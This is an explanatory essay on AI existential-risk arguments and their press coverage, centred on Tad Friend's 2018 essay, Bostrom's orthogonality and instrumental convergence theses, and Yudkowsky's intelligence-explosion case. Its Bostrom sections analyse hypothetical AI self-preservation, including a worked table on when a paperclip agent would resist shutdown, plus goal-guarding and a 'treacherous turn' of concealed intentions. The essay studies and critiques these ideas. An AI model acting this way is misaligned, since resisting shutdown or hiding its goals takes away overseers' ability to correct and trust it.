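# Tad Friend's 2018 essay on AI risk and the arguments of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Musk

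## Tad Friend's essay and the debate it entered

"How Frightened Should We Be of A.I.?" is an essay by the American journalist Tad Friend, which The New Yorker published in May 2018. For several years before that, newspapers and magazines had been telling general readers that machines more intelligent than people might destroy humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the best-known arguments for taking that idea seriously, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk did more than almost anyone to publicise it.

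Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks that people can do, so a program that only plays chess is not AGI, however well it plays. Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain. AGI could exist for a long time without superintelligence, and much of the dispute is about whether, and how fast, one would lead to the other. Neither definition requires consciousness, feelings or ill will.

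An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. In writing about AI, the term tends to suggest a more specific scenario. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who examined 81 peer-reviewed papers, describe existential-risk positions as treating AI as a potentially autonomous agent that seeks power and seizes control of critical infrastructure or of humanity as a whole. They add that people still dispute whether AI could outgrow human control at all. The definition is broader than this scenario, so a dictatorship that used obedient AI to make itself permanent could also qualify.

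### Friend and his profile of Sam Altman

Friend, born in Buffalo in 1962, studied at Harvard and was a contributing editor at Esquire and other magazines before joining The New Yorker as a staff writer in 1998. He writes the magazine's "Letter from California". His books include a collection of articles and two memoirs. He is not a science specialist, but he had written about extinction before he wrote about AI. His short e-book *Planet Killers* (2011) covers near-Earth objects and the contested science of defending the planet against them.

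Friend's best-documented piece on AI before the 2018 essay is a profile of Sam Altman in the issue of 10 October 2016. Altman was then president of Y Combinator, a company that trains batches of start-ups and helps them find investors. He also ran OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, with Musk. In *Why Y Combinator Sam Altman Is Silicon Valley in a Bottle*, the business journalist Adam Lashinsky (2016) called the profile "remarkable" and recommended it to anyone who wanted to understand Silicon Valley, but found it maddening that a 31-year-old futurist should get thirteen magazine pages. Lashinsky described Altman as, among other things, "a warrior for the battle for the human race" against AI's destructive potential.

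In the most widely circulated passage, which the San Francisco news site SFist reprinted, Altman tells some startled listeners that one of his hobbies is preparing for survival. He says his friends talk about the end of the world when they get drunk. His first scenario is a man-made virus. After a Dutch laboratory made the H5N1 bird flu highly contagious, he says, the chance that somebody would release a lethal synthetic virus within twenty years became "nonzero". The other popular scenarios, he says, are "A.I. that attacks us" and nuclear war over scarce resources. He then lists his supplies, which include guns, gold, antibiotics, potassium iodide and gas masks. SFist also quotes Friend's description of Altman's backup plan for a pandemic, which is to fly to the investor Peter Thiel's house in New Zealand.

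Retellings departed from Altman's quoted words. SFist opened by saying that Altman sees "an apocalypse caused by artificial intelligence" in the future, but in the passage it quotes, he begins with the virus and mentions AI as something friends bring up over drinks. Other parts of the long profile may support SFist's reading, and SFist does report that Altman shared a belief about dangerous AI with Musk. Business Insider wrote that the AI becomes "sentient" before it attacks, a word absent from the quotation. Seven years later, when a boardroom crisis at OpenAI had made Altman front-page news, Fortune (2023) combined two scenarios, so that AI uprisings set nations fighting over resources. The Deep Dive's *An Old Profile Reveals Sam Altman Has Guns and IDF Gas Masks* adds in its headline that he has them "In Case AI Takes Over". The supplies fit the other dangers better, since antibiotics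 are for infections and potassium iodide protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine.

Unlike the others, Business Insider also asked Altman, and his emailed reply was far from a prediction of an AI apocalypse. He said that most of his friends do not expect the world to end, and that there is "some tiny amount of tail risk worth planning for" (a tail risk is a small chance of an extreme outcome).

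Friend introduced none of this distortion. The passage, as SFist reprints it, keeps all of Altman's hedges, because Friend let him talk at length and wrote down what he said. This is modestly to Friend's credit as a reporter, though the passage comes from a different article.

### What can be known about the 2018 essay

The research tools could not open the magazine's page for "How Frightened Should We Be of A.I.?", and the research found no independent commentary describing the essay's contents or reception. This report therefore does not cover Friend's wording, examples or conclusions, or judge whether he reported Bostrom, Yudkowsky or Musk correctly. Only the title can be discussed here. Its question is how frightened to be, which is a better question than whether to be afraid, but magazine titles are weak evidence of what a writer thinks. Editors often choose them, and the Altman profile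 had two: "Adding a Zero" in print and "Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny" online.

The New Yorker had covered AI risk before Friend's essay. In November 2015, a year after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out, the magazine ran a long article on him, which Conn (2015) drew attention to in *From The New Yorker*. A month after Friend's essay, The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) described the effect of *Superintelligence* on the discussion of AI as "outsize" and added that some would call it fear-mongering.

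### Press coverage of AI risk from 2014 to 2018

News coverage of AI in general grew steeply in these years. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reviews earlier research and dates the start of the increase to around 2014 to 2016. Some of the studies it covers found that the volume rose by orders of magnitude. One, by Brantner and Saurwein, found that about 40% of all mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 were in articles from 2018. Another, by Nguyen and Hekman, found a decline after 2018 and proposed that year as the peak of the "hype cycle", at least in quality English-language media. Friend's essay therefore came out at or near the peak.

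Most of this coverage did not express fear of AI. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) is the closest study of its tone. Fast and Horvitz took every New York Times article from 1986 to mid-2016, more than three million, and extracted some 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated it from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked which hopes and fears it expressed. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI did grow, to more than triple its 1980s level.

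The tripling started from a low base. Fast and Horvitz counted only 231 mentions of loss of control in the whole period, and they accepted a label if even one of three workers had applied it. When they checked that rule on another topic, military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. The upward trend could easily be real despite errors of that size, since the same rule applied to every year, but the exact multiple is less reliable. The data also stop two years before Friend's essay.

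Other studies had similar findings but disagreed somewhat about tone. According to the summary in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), a study of five large American newspapers from 2009 to 2018 found that business and technology dominated the coverage. A study reaching back to 1956 found most AI news positive, while another found a more critical tone emerging as the subject became widespread in the mid-2010s. None of these studies measured accuracy, and *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) observes that research on AI news has hardly engaged with AI risks. The evidence on how well journalists explained the arguments about superintelligence consists mostly of complaints from people who had a stake in the matter.

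In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded the year before, published an open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI, following a closed meeting of about 70 researchers in Puerto Rico. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an early and angry criticism of the press coverage, accused CNET and BBC News of presenting a mild document as a call to save mankind from machines. Neither outlet had quoted anyone who worked on the letter. The article complained that reporters instead used old remarks by Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of them an AI researcher. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell who had contributed to the letter, said that the popular press "goes for this really extreme angle of superintelligence", which was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya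 Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was alarmed that the coverage dealt almost entirely with superintelligence.

After Musk announced $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, with FLI to hand out the grants, Popular Science added a note conceding that it had underplayed the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence. The press had exaggerated the letter, but Popular Science, in criticizing that coverage, had made the people behind the letter sound calmer than some of them were. Selman spoke for many researchers, but the letter's companion document included a section on superintelligence because a minority were extremely concerned about it.

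Researchers who took the danger seriously also had complaints, but theirs were about dismissal rather than alarmism. Oren Etzioni, then director of the Allen Institute for AI, published an article whose subtitle said that few of the people who really know see AI as a threat to humanity, and he cited a survey as support. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had answered that survey. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review, he and a colleague replied that Etzioni had misconstrued his answer, misread results that actually agreed with those Bostrom cites, and distracted readers from the main argument of Bostrom's book.

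In *Panic and Privilege*, the AI historian Pamela McCorduck (2020) explained this wave of writing by who was producing it. She gave "The Robots Are Winning!" and "Killer Robots are Next!" as typical titles. She argued that privileged white men had always been the smartest people around and could not bear the thought of something smarter. She may be right about some of them, but a writer's motive is a poor guide to whether he has reported an argument accurately.

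### Four tests of an accurate popular account

These disputes suggest the four tests below for an article such as Friend's. They assess whether a reader learns what Bostrom, Yudkowsky or Musk claimed. An article could pass all four even if the argument it conveys is wrong.

Arguments about superintelligence are mostly conditional. If people build one, its goals conflict with human survival, and nobody can correct it in time, the result is catastrophe. Someone can accept that reasoning and still think catastrophe improbable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that all the conditions hold, and a 90% chance of catastrophe if they do. The chance of catastrophe by that route is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. A journalist who leaves out the "if" and reports 90% overstates the danger tenfold, even if every quotation is accurate.

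A good article on AI risk separates what is possible from what is likely. When Musk announced his donation, he said that "you can construct scenarios where recovery of human civilization does not occur." Taken literally, this means only that such scenarios are conceivable, and the same goes for Altman's "nonzero". An article can mislead by treating a possible disaster as likely, or by treating an unlikely one as nothing to worry about. Conn (2016), in *When AI Journalism Goes Bad*, an FLI complaint about two articles in Slate, handles this better than most. Conn thinks a superintelligent system quite probably would not try to wipe out life on Earth, and objects only that nobody can guarantee it. Whether a small chance of extinction justifies much effort is then a judgment about stakes, and an honest writer presents it as one.

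Philosophers use thought experiments as illustrations, inventing a case to isolate one feature of an argument. Such a case can show that a combination of properties is coherent, but not that it is likely. One of the Slate articles, by Michael Chorost, objected to an example from Bostrom's book in which a superintelligence covers the planet with some useless product, saying that the machine would need time and resources to do it. "Of course it would," Conn answered. The worry is that it might get them without anyone noticing. Sceptics can also treat an illustration as proof. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared the feared superintelligence to the modern corporation and concluded that the fear was misplaced. The blog post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) likened this to trying to settle whether black holes exist by pointing out that the Pentagon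 budget is one.

One test of an article about AI risk is whether it attributes each claim to the right person. The other Slate article, by Adam Elkus, faulted Russell for asking how machines could obey human values without asking whose values those should be. But Conn points out that Russell, in a talk at CERN that January, had named the differences in values between individuals and cultures among the obvious difficulties. Conn was defending an ally, but anyone can check the talk. Headlines about Altman presented his friends' scenarios as his own forecast. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's claims are harder for a journalist to attribute, because much of Bostrom's 2014 book resembles what Yudkowsky had been writing online for about fifteen years, and the two do not agree on everything.

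## Bostrom's case: intelligence, goals and the paperclip example

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published the core of his argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). He argued that an intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that machines with very different goals would find many of the same things useful. A chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* has the same title and covers the same material, and the surrounding chapters add the other premises behind his warning about AI.

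### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's first claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Orthogonal axes on a graph are at right angles, so a point's position on one doesn't determine its position on the other.

Bostrom's argument depends heavily on what he means by "intelligence", which is skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. In this sense, a mind is intelligent if it is good at achieving its goals, whatever they are. Searching for a good plan is much the same whether the goal is to cure malaria or, in one of his examples, to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

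Many people feel that a truly intelligent being would notice that counting sand is pointless. Bostrom's first reply draws on David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every fact, including facts about what is good, and still want only to count sand. The thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. The AI might have desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produced, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that would motivate it differently. Its design might also be so alien that it had nothing resembling beliefs and desires.

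He treats morality in a similar way, using a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could be a superb planner either way. Likewise, there may be moral truths that would move any fully rational agent, but an AI might lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still be very good at achieving its goals. This reply works, but it doesn't refute the view that wisdom is part of intelligence. Bostrom is only asking people who hold that view to worry about a narrower ability, skill at achieving goals.

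The thesis has some minor exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind that could rewrite itself and strongly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. A footnote adds a more important limit: Bostrom is claiming only that most combinations are "logically possible". It might be very hard in practice to give a superintelligence a particular goal, humane or otherwise. So the thesis gives no probability that an AI will be dangerous, and an AI devoted to human welfare is as possible as one that counts sand. Bostrom does think the sand-counter would be easier to build, because its goal is much simpler than human values, but that is a separate claim that he discusses in only a few sentences.

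### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom suggests three ways to try to predict the behaviour of an AI that could have almost any goal. You could find out what goal the designers intended and assume they succeeded. If the AI is a detailed copy of a human brain, you could cautiously expect it to have human motives. Bostrom develops the third approach, which is to ask what would be useful to an agent with almost any goal.

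An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps to reach a final goal. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He credits the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro with two pioneering papers on the idea, but dislikes Omohundro's word for these tendencies, "drives", because it suggests an inner urge. Most people fill out a tax return because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly everything else they want, not because they have a drive to do it.

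Self-preservation comes first on Bostrom's list. An agent whose goal concerns the future can usually do more to achieve it by surviving, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

The second is keeping its final goals unchanged, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. An agent that wants paperclips has a reason to prevent anyone from changing what it wants, since fewer paperclips would get made if they did. For software, he considers this more basic than survival, because a program can copy itself or move to another machine, and its goal is served as long as something continues to pursue it. He allows several exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others will trust it in a bargain, or because it wants to become a certain kind of agent, as people do when they decide to have a child they know they will come to love. Nine years earlier, Bostrom (2003) had used the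 same reasoning in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to reassure readers that a superintelligence that started out friendly would not deliberately stop being friendly. The argument applies equally to good and bad goals, which is why he puts so much weight on getting the initial goals right.

The third is cognitive enhancement, since an agent that reasons better will usually make better decisions. But thinking uses resources, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need to do much of it. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. He expects the reason for enhancement to be very strong in the special case where an agent has nearly unlimited ambitions and a chance to become the first superintelligence.

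The fourth instrumental goal is better technology, which lets an agent get more of what it values from the same materials. Whether a technology is better depends on the agent's goals, so the handloom weavers who opposed mechanical looms may have had good reasons.

The last instrumental goal Bostrom describes is acquiring resources. With advanced technology, matter and energy could serve almost any purpose, and self-copying space probes could make it very easy to collect more. Even an agent with a modest goal might keep using resources. Bostrom imagines one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could use further resources to keep checking the number, each time becoming very slightly more certain that there are 32. It would do so only if checking took away nothing it valued and it had nothing better to do. Bostrom also grants that agents without technology that makes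 expansion easy, or with rivals of similar power, might not find it worthwhile.

### A worked example

*Paperclip maximizer*, by Yudkowsky, defines such a machine as an agent that always prefers the action it expects to lead to more paperclips. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the agent expects to make 900 paperclips if it keeps running and none if its owners switch it off. If it can avoid shutdown without making fewer paperclips, it will, even though it neither fears death nor dislikes its owners. An agent that expected to make 900 doses of vaccine, and had that as its goal, would have the same reason to keep running.

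Now suppose that resisting uses up materials that would have made some of the paperclips.

| Situation | Paperclips if it resists | Paperclips if it accepts shutdown | What serves the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting costs nothing | 900 | 0 | Resisting |
| Resisting costs 200 paperclips | 700 | 0 | Resisting |
| Resisting costs 900 paperclips | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Resisting costs 200, and the owners will restart it after a repair | 700 | 800 | Accepting |

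In general, if resisting reduces the agent's output by *c* paperclips and the agent expects *a* paperclips after accepting shutdown, resisting serves its goal only when 900 − *c* is greater than *a*. The agent has no reason to resist when resisting would lose enough paperclips, or when shutdown does little harm to the goal. In the last row, it would make no difference if the owners scrapped the agent and installed another machine that made the same 800 paperclips. But an agent far more capable than its owners might be able to resist them and lose almost no paperclips, so the danger depends heavily on how powerful the agent is.

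### Where the paperclips came from

The paperclip example is older than either thesis. Bostrom used it twice in the 2003 paper, first to argue that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. He described a superintelligence that wants only to serve humanity, "with no desire whatsoever to revolt", and then a paperclip maker that would "resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal". A few pages later he used the example to illustrate the risk that well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

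Yudkowsky may have thought of the paperclip example before Bostrom did. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, traces the idea to a message he sent to the Extropians, a mailing list for technological optimists. The earliest known message of this kind dates from March 2003, about five months before Bostrom's paper appeared online. But Bostrom wrote the paper for a conference that summer, presumably some months ahead, so the dates do not settle who thought of it first.

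According to the wiki entry, the example uses paperclips because nobody was likely to build such a machine and nobody has strong feelings about paperclips, as they might about curing cancer or winning wars. The example was meant to show that a competently built AI with no malice could still destroy humanity by using up what people need to live.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky drew different lessons from the paperclip example. In Bostrom's version, the programmers specify the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant a case in which people try to give the AI one goal, but its internal processes settle on another that looks completely arbitrary to us, such as making tiny molecular shapes that happen to resemble paperclips. AI researchers now call Bostrom's case an outer alignment failure and Yudkowsky's an inner one. The familiar story of a factory owner who asks for paperclips and gets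 far too many illustrates only outer failure. Someone who knows only that story might conclude that the remedy is to word requests more carefully, which would not help with inner failure.

### From the two theses to catastrophe

Neither thesis implies a disaster. An AI that wanted to cover the world with paperclips but had only the abilities of a chess program would harm nobody. According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map on a website of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, the book's central conclusion is that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome if there is an intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence as AI systems design better AI systems, and the map describes it as a serious possibility. Bostrom needs several premises besides the two theses to reach his conclusion.

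One of them is that the first superintelligence must be able to bring the world's resources, including people, under its control. In 2003 Bostrom thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might be very quick, "perhaps a matter of days rather than years". A system that rose so fast could gain what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could stop it. Much of the book's case for catastrophe depends on this speed, because if progress were slower, or several systems of similar strength appeared together, people or rival systems might hold the leader in check.

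The second is that people fail to give the machine goals compatible with human survival. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a failure called perverse instantiation, in which an AI achieves exactly the goal it has, but by a method its makers would have hated. The legal philosopher John Danaher explains why programmers might not foresee this in an analysis on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank. People's habits of thought filter out bizarre solutions before they consider them, and an AI might have no such filters. In one of the book's examples, the most effective way for an AI to please its sponsor is to turn him into "a grinning idiot". The AI may understand that he would have objected, but respecting his objection is not part of its goal.

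Third, nobody corrects the mistake in time. Bostrom argues that the seemingly obvious safeguard of testing the AI while it is still weak could fail because of what he calls the treacherous turn. A weak AI with a goal its makers would reject has a reason to behave well, since they would otherwise change it or switch it off. It loses that reason once it is strong enough to win. It might therefore "temporarily conceal its canny new idea" until resistance is useless. Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), called the chapter containing this argument the most important in the book and predicted that critics would attack its "interesting" forms of reasoning.

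Both a safe AI and a patient, dangerous one would be expected to behave well, so no amount of good behaviour could prove Bostrom wrong. This is a sound reason not to rely on good behaviour alone, but it isn't evidence that any particular AI is deceptive. The argument also rests on the assumptions that the AI can plan around its makers and that they can discover its goals only by watching what it does.

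The last premise is that keeping people alive does not serve the machine's goal. Bostrom puts this in a single footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." If people were useful to an AI, or if it cared about them even slightly, it might leave them alone.

*Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for an online reading group, remarks that such a disaster "supposes we have a great deal of success" in building a capable agent. Readers can also accept some of the premises without accepting the rest. A reader who gave each of the four a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would put the chance of all four at 24%. At 90% each, it would be 66%. Moderate disagreements about the premises can therefore lead to very different levels of fear, even between people who fully accept both theses.

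### What popular versions change

Readers can detect the usual distortions of this argument by using the previous section's tests for an accurate popular account, which cover conditions, likelihood, illustrations and attribution.

Bostrom's AI bears nobody any ill will, although the most common misreading of his argument makes it malicious. In *The Superintelligent Will* he imagines an AI that calculates the digits of pi and cooperates with people for as long as that is the best way to get more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". The claim is conditional, and the change in behavior would come from a change in the AI's situation rather than its feelings.

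Consciousness is another addition, as when Business Insider called the AI in Sam Altman's scenario "sentient". Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on it. In 2003 he left open whether an AI would be conscious, referring to "the inner conscious life of an artificial intellect, if it has one". A journalist who writes that the danger begins when machines become conscious gives readers a reassurance that Bostrom never offered, because a machine without consciousness could be just as dangerous.

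Bostrom uses the AI that maximizes paperclips as an illustration, and nobody in this debate expects the scenario to happen literally. When he introduces the example in 2012, he writes only that one can "easily conceive" of an AI with this goal. Writers who mock the scenario as far-fetched, or report it as a warning from Oxford, mistake it for a prediction. Bostrom does regard the broader danger as more than a logical possibility. He writes that many intelligent agents are *likely* to pursue the convergent goals, and the book treats catastrophe as a plausible default.

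Bostrom named and defined the two theses, but he credits Omohundro with the idea behind the second, and the paperclip example may be Yudkowsky's. Calling all of it "Bostrom's theory" is therefore partly wrong.

### Bostrom's views from 2024 to 2026

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. That year Bostrom published *Deep Utopia*, a book about what people would do with their lives if AI solved all their problems. By September 2025 he thought the world was on its way to AGI. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) quotes him telling The London Standard, "It's all happening now."

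Bostrom's emphasis changed most clearly in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might be able to cure, so never building one is not safe either.

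In his simplest calculation, people alive today have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, life expectancy after a launch is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

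The 97% is the highest risk at which launching would be worthwhile in this simple model, not Bostrom's estimate of the actual risk. It also doesn't mean that people should launch at once, because waiting allows time for safety research. In his next model, 1 in 40 people die of ordinary causes during each year of delay, while the danger from AI falls. If safety research cut that danger by 10% a year, the best time to launch under his formula would be when it had fallen to about 19%. From a starting point of 50%, this would take a little over nine years. Many people would find a 19% chance of killing everyone alive appalling, but launching is still the better choice in the model because the possible gain in years of life is so large.

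Later versions add other considerations, such as caring less about the distant future. Bostrom also expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He sums up the practical upshot as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to pause, perhaps for months or a few years, before fully deploying it. He lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire, and says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

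These calculations count only people who already exist. Bostrom ended his 2014 book by calling the reduction of existential risk our principal moral priority, at least from an impersonal point of view, which also counts possible future generations. Extinction would prevent all of them from living, so including them could justify a much longer wait. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on an online forum, he said that he had originally planned to cover that perspective too, and that the paper left out important factors.

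Bostrom has changed his emphasis more than his argument. He doesn't withdraw the orthogonality or instrumental convergence thesis in the 2026 paper, and every model in it includes a possible catastrophe. He does now write that it is "far from certain that all humans would die" if a misaligned superintelligence were deployed. But he was already enthusiastic about the technology in 2003, when he ended the paper containing the paperclip example by recommending that superintelligence be developed "with great care, as soon as possible", partly because it could protect people from other dangers.

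Readers have understood the new paper differently. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 445* that for Bostrom superintelligence is worth pursuing even at a "non-zero" risk to the species, which understates the paper's limit of 97%. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the people who have influenced him most, read the paper as a case for accelerating AI and called that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

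The press picked out the paper's lifespan estimate. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) gives the figure of 1,400 years, though the article's summary calls the estimate theoretical. The paper assumes that people's chance of dying in any given year stays at the level for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, roughly 0.07%, and never rises with age. At that rate, those people would live for about another 1,400 years on average.

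## Yudkowsky's warnings and Musk's public alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Yudkowsky (2008) set out his case at length in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited. While Bostrom's argument begins with the nature of intelligence and goals, Yudkowsky's begins with the people judging the danger, who he thinks are badly equipped to imagine minds unlike their own.

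### Misjudging unfamiliar minds

People predict each other's behavior by imagining themselves in the other person's place. They do this without noticing, and it works because human brains are so alike. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) describes an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil. The subjects firmly believed that God could be in many places at once, but when they retold stories about God, they described him as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about an all-seeing computer called Uncomp and made the same mistake, though less often. So someone can sincerely believe that an AI is nothing like a person and still picture it as one.

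Yudkowsky's comic example is the old science-fiction magazine cover on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and did not consider whether an insect would. Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake when they expect an AI to resent its masters or to be kind. He thinks two AIs might differ more from each other than a person does from a petunia, because "AI" covers every mind that anyone could build.

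Yudkowsky also warns against what he calls the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, the argument that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. The argument doesn't show that the superintelligence would have a motive to bake them. Yudkowsky sees the same gap in an argument from his own side, "AI could wipe out humanity, therefore we should not build it." Many news stories about killer machines have it too.

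### The intelligence explosion

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still.

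Good was hopeful about this. He wrote that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine, and that it would be the last invention people need ever make. He attached a condition, which the science-fiction writer Vinge quotes in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, that the machine must be "docile enough" to tell us how to keep it under control. Organism.earth's page of Good's sayings, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, cuts the sentence off before the condition, so what he wrote as a warning reads as a promise.

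Good's argument does not specify how fast an intelligence explosion would happen. Yudkowsky argues that it could be sudden, using an analogy to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago squash court in 1942. The workers added uranium and graphite layer by layer, and nothing dramatic happened until the pile passed a threshold. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of neutrons from each split atom that go on to split another. Yudkowsky compares *k* to the number of further improvements that one improvement to an AI makes possible.

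He compares a *k* of 0.9994 with a *k* of 1.0006. In the first case, one improvement leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,667, before the process dies out. In the second, the number of improvements in each round doubles about every 1,155 rounds and never stops growing. The two values differ by only about 0.1 per cent, so slow and steady research could abruptly set off an explosion. If each round takes a computer seconds rather than months, the explosion could be over before people react.

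The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't establish what *k* is for AI or whether it stays constant. The easiest improvements come first, and later ones may be much harder. Yudkowsky knew this. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) said the pace depended on those two opposing pressures and was hard to estimate, though they expected it to be high. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the returns on improving intelligence as an open research problem and proposed that each side write down its assumed curve and check it against history. In the 2008 chapter, he considered sharp jumps likely but refused to give narrow odds, and he wanted a safety strategy that would also work if they never came.

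### "Made out of atoms"

Yudkowsky's best-known sentence comes from the chapter's passage about speed. He imagines a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person. A week of waiting would feel to it like almost 20,000 years, so it would look for the quickest way to get fast tools in the physical world. In one route, which he says plainly he made up, the AI works out how proteins fold, has custom-made molecules delivered by courier, and uses them to build tiny machines that copy themselves, all in about a week.

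An AI with such machines could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. Yudkowsky writes that this would be fatal if the AI did not consider the effect on living things. He then says that the AI neither hates nor loves people, who are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else."

The sentence therefore describes an AI that can take almost anything apart and whose goal takes no account of people. Quoted alone, it sounds like a fact about AI in general. It also suggests that the AI would target our bodies, which are a negligible share of the matter on Earth. Yudkowsky and colleagues made the point less vividly in 2010, under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice". They wrote that people need scarce resources to live and that an AI might use those resources for something else. An AI that took all the available energy, for example, would not need to attack people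 to harm them.

In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky called leaving people alive an opportunity cost for the AI, which would give up whatever else it could have made from them. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are "not 'automatically nice'", a much weaker claim than that they will kill everyone. An AI's indifference is enough to kill people only if the AI can take what they need and nobody can stop it.

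### No fire alarm

By 2017 many AI researchers were willing to discuss the danger but thought it too early to work on. Yudkowsky answered them in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017). He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of eight groups of three, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student alone reacted 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10%. People hold back because they don't want to look foolish. Yudkowsky says a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everybody hears it and knows that everybody else does, so people can leave without embarrassment.

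Yudkowsky argues that there will never be a fire alarm for AGI. People will be able to explain away each advance, and even experts close to a breakthrough often do not see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible.

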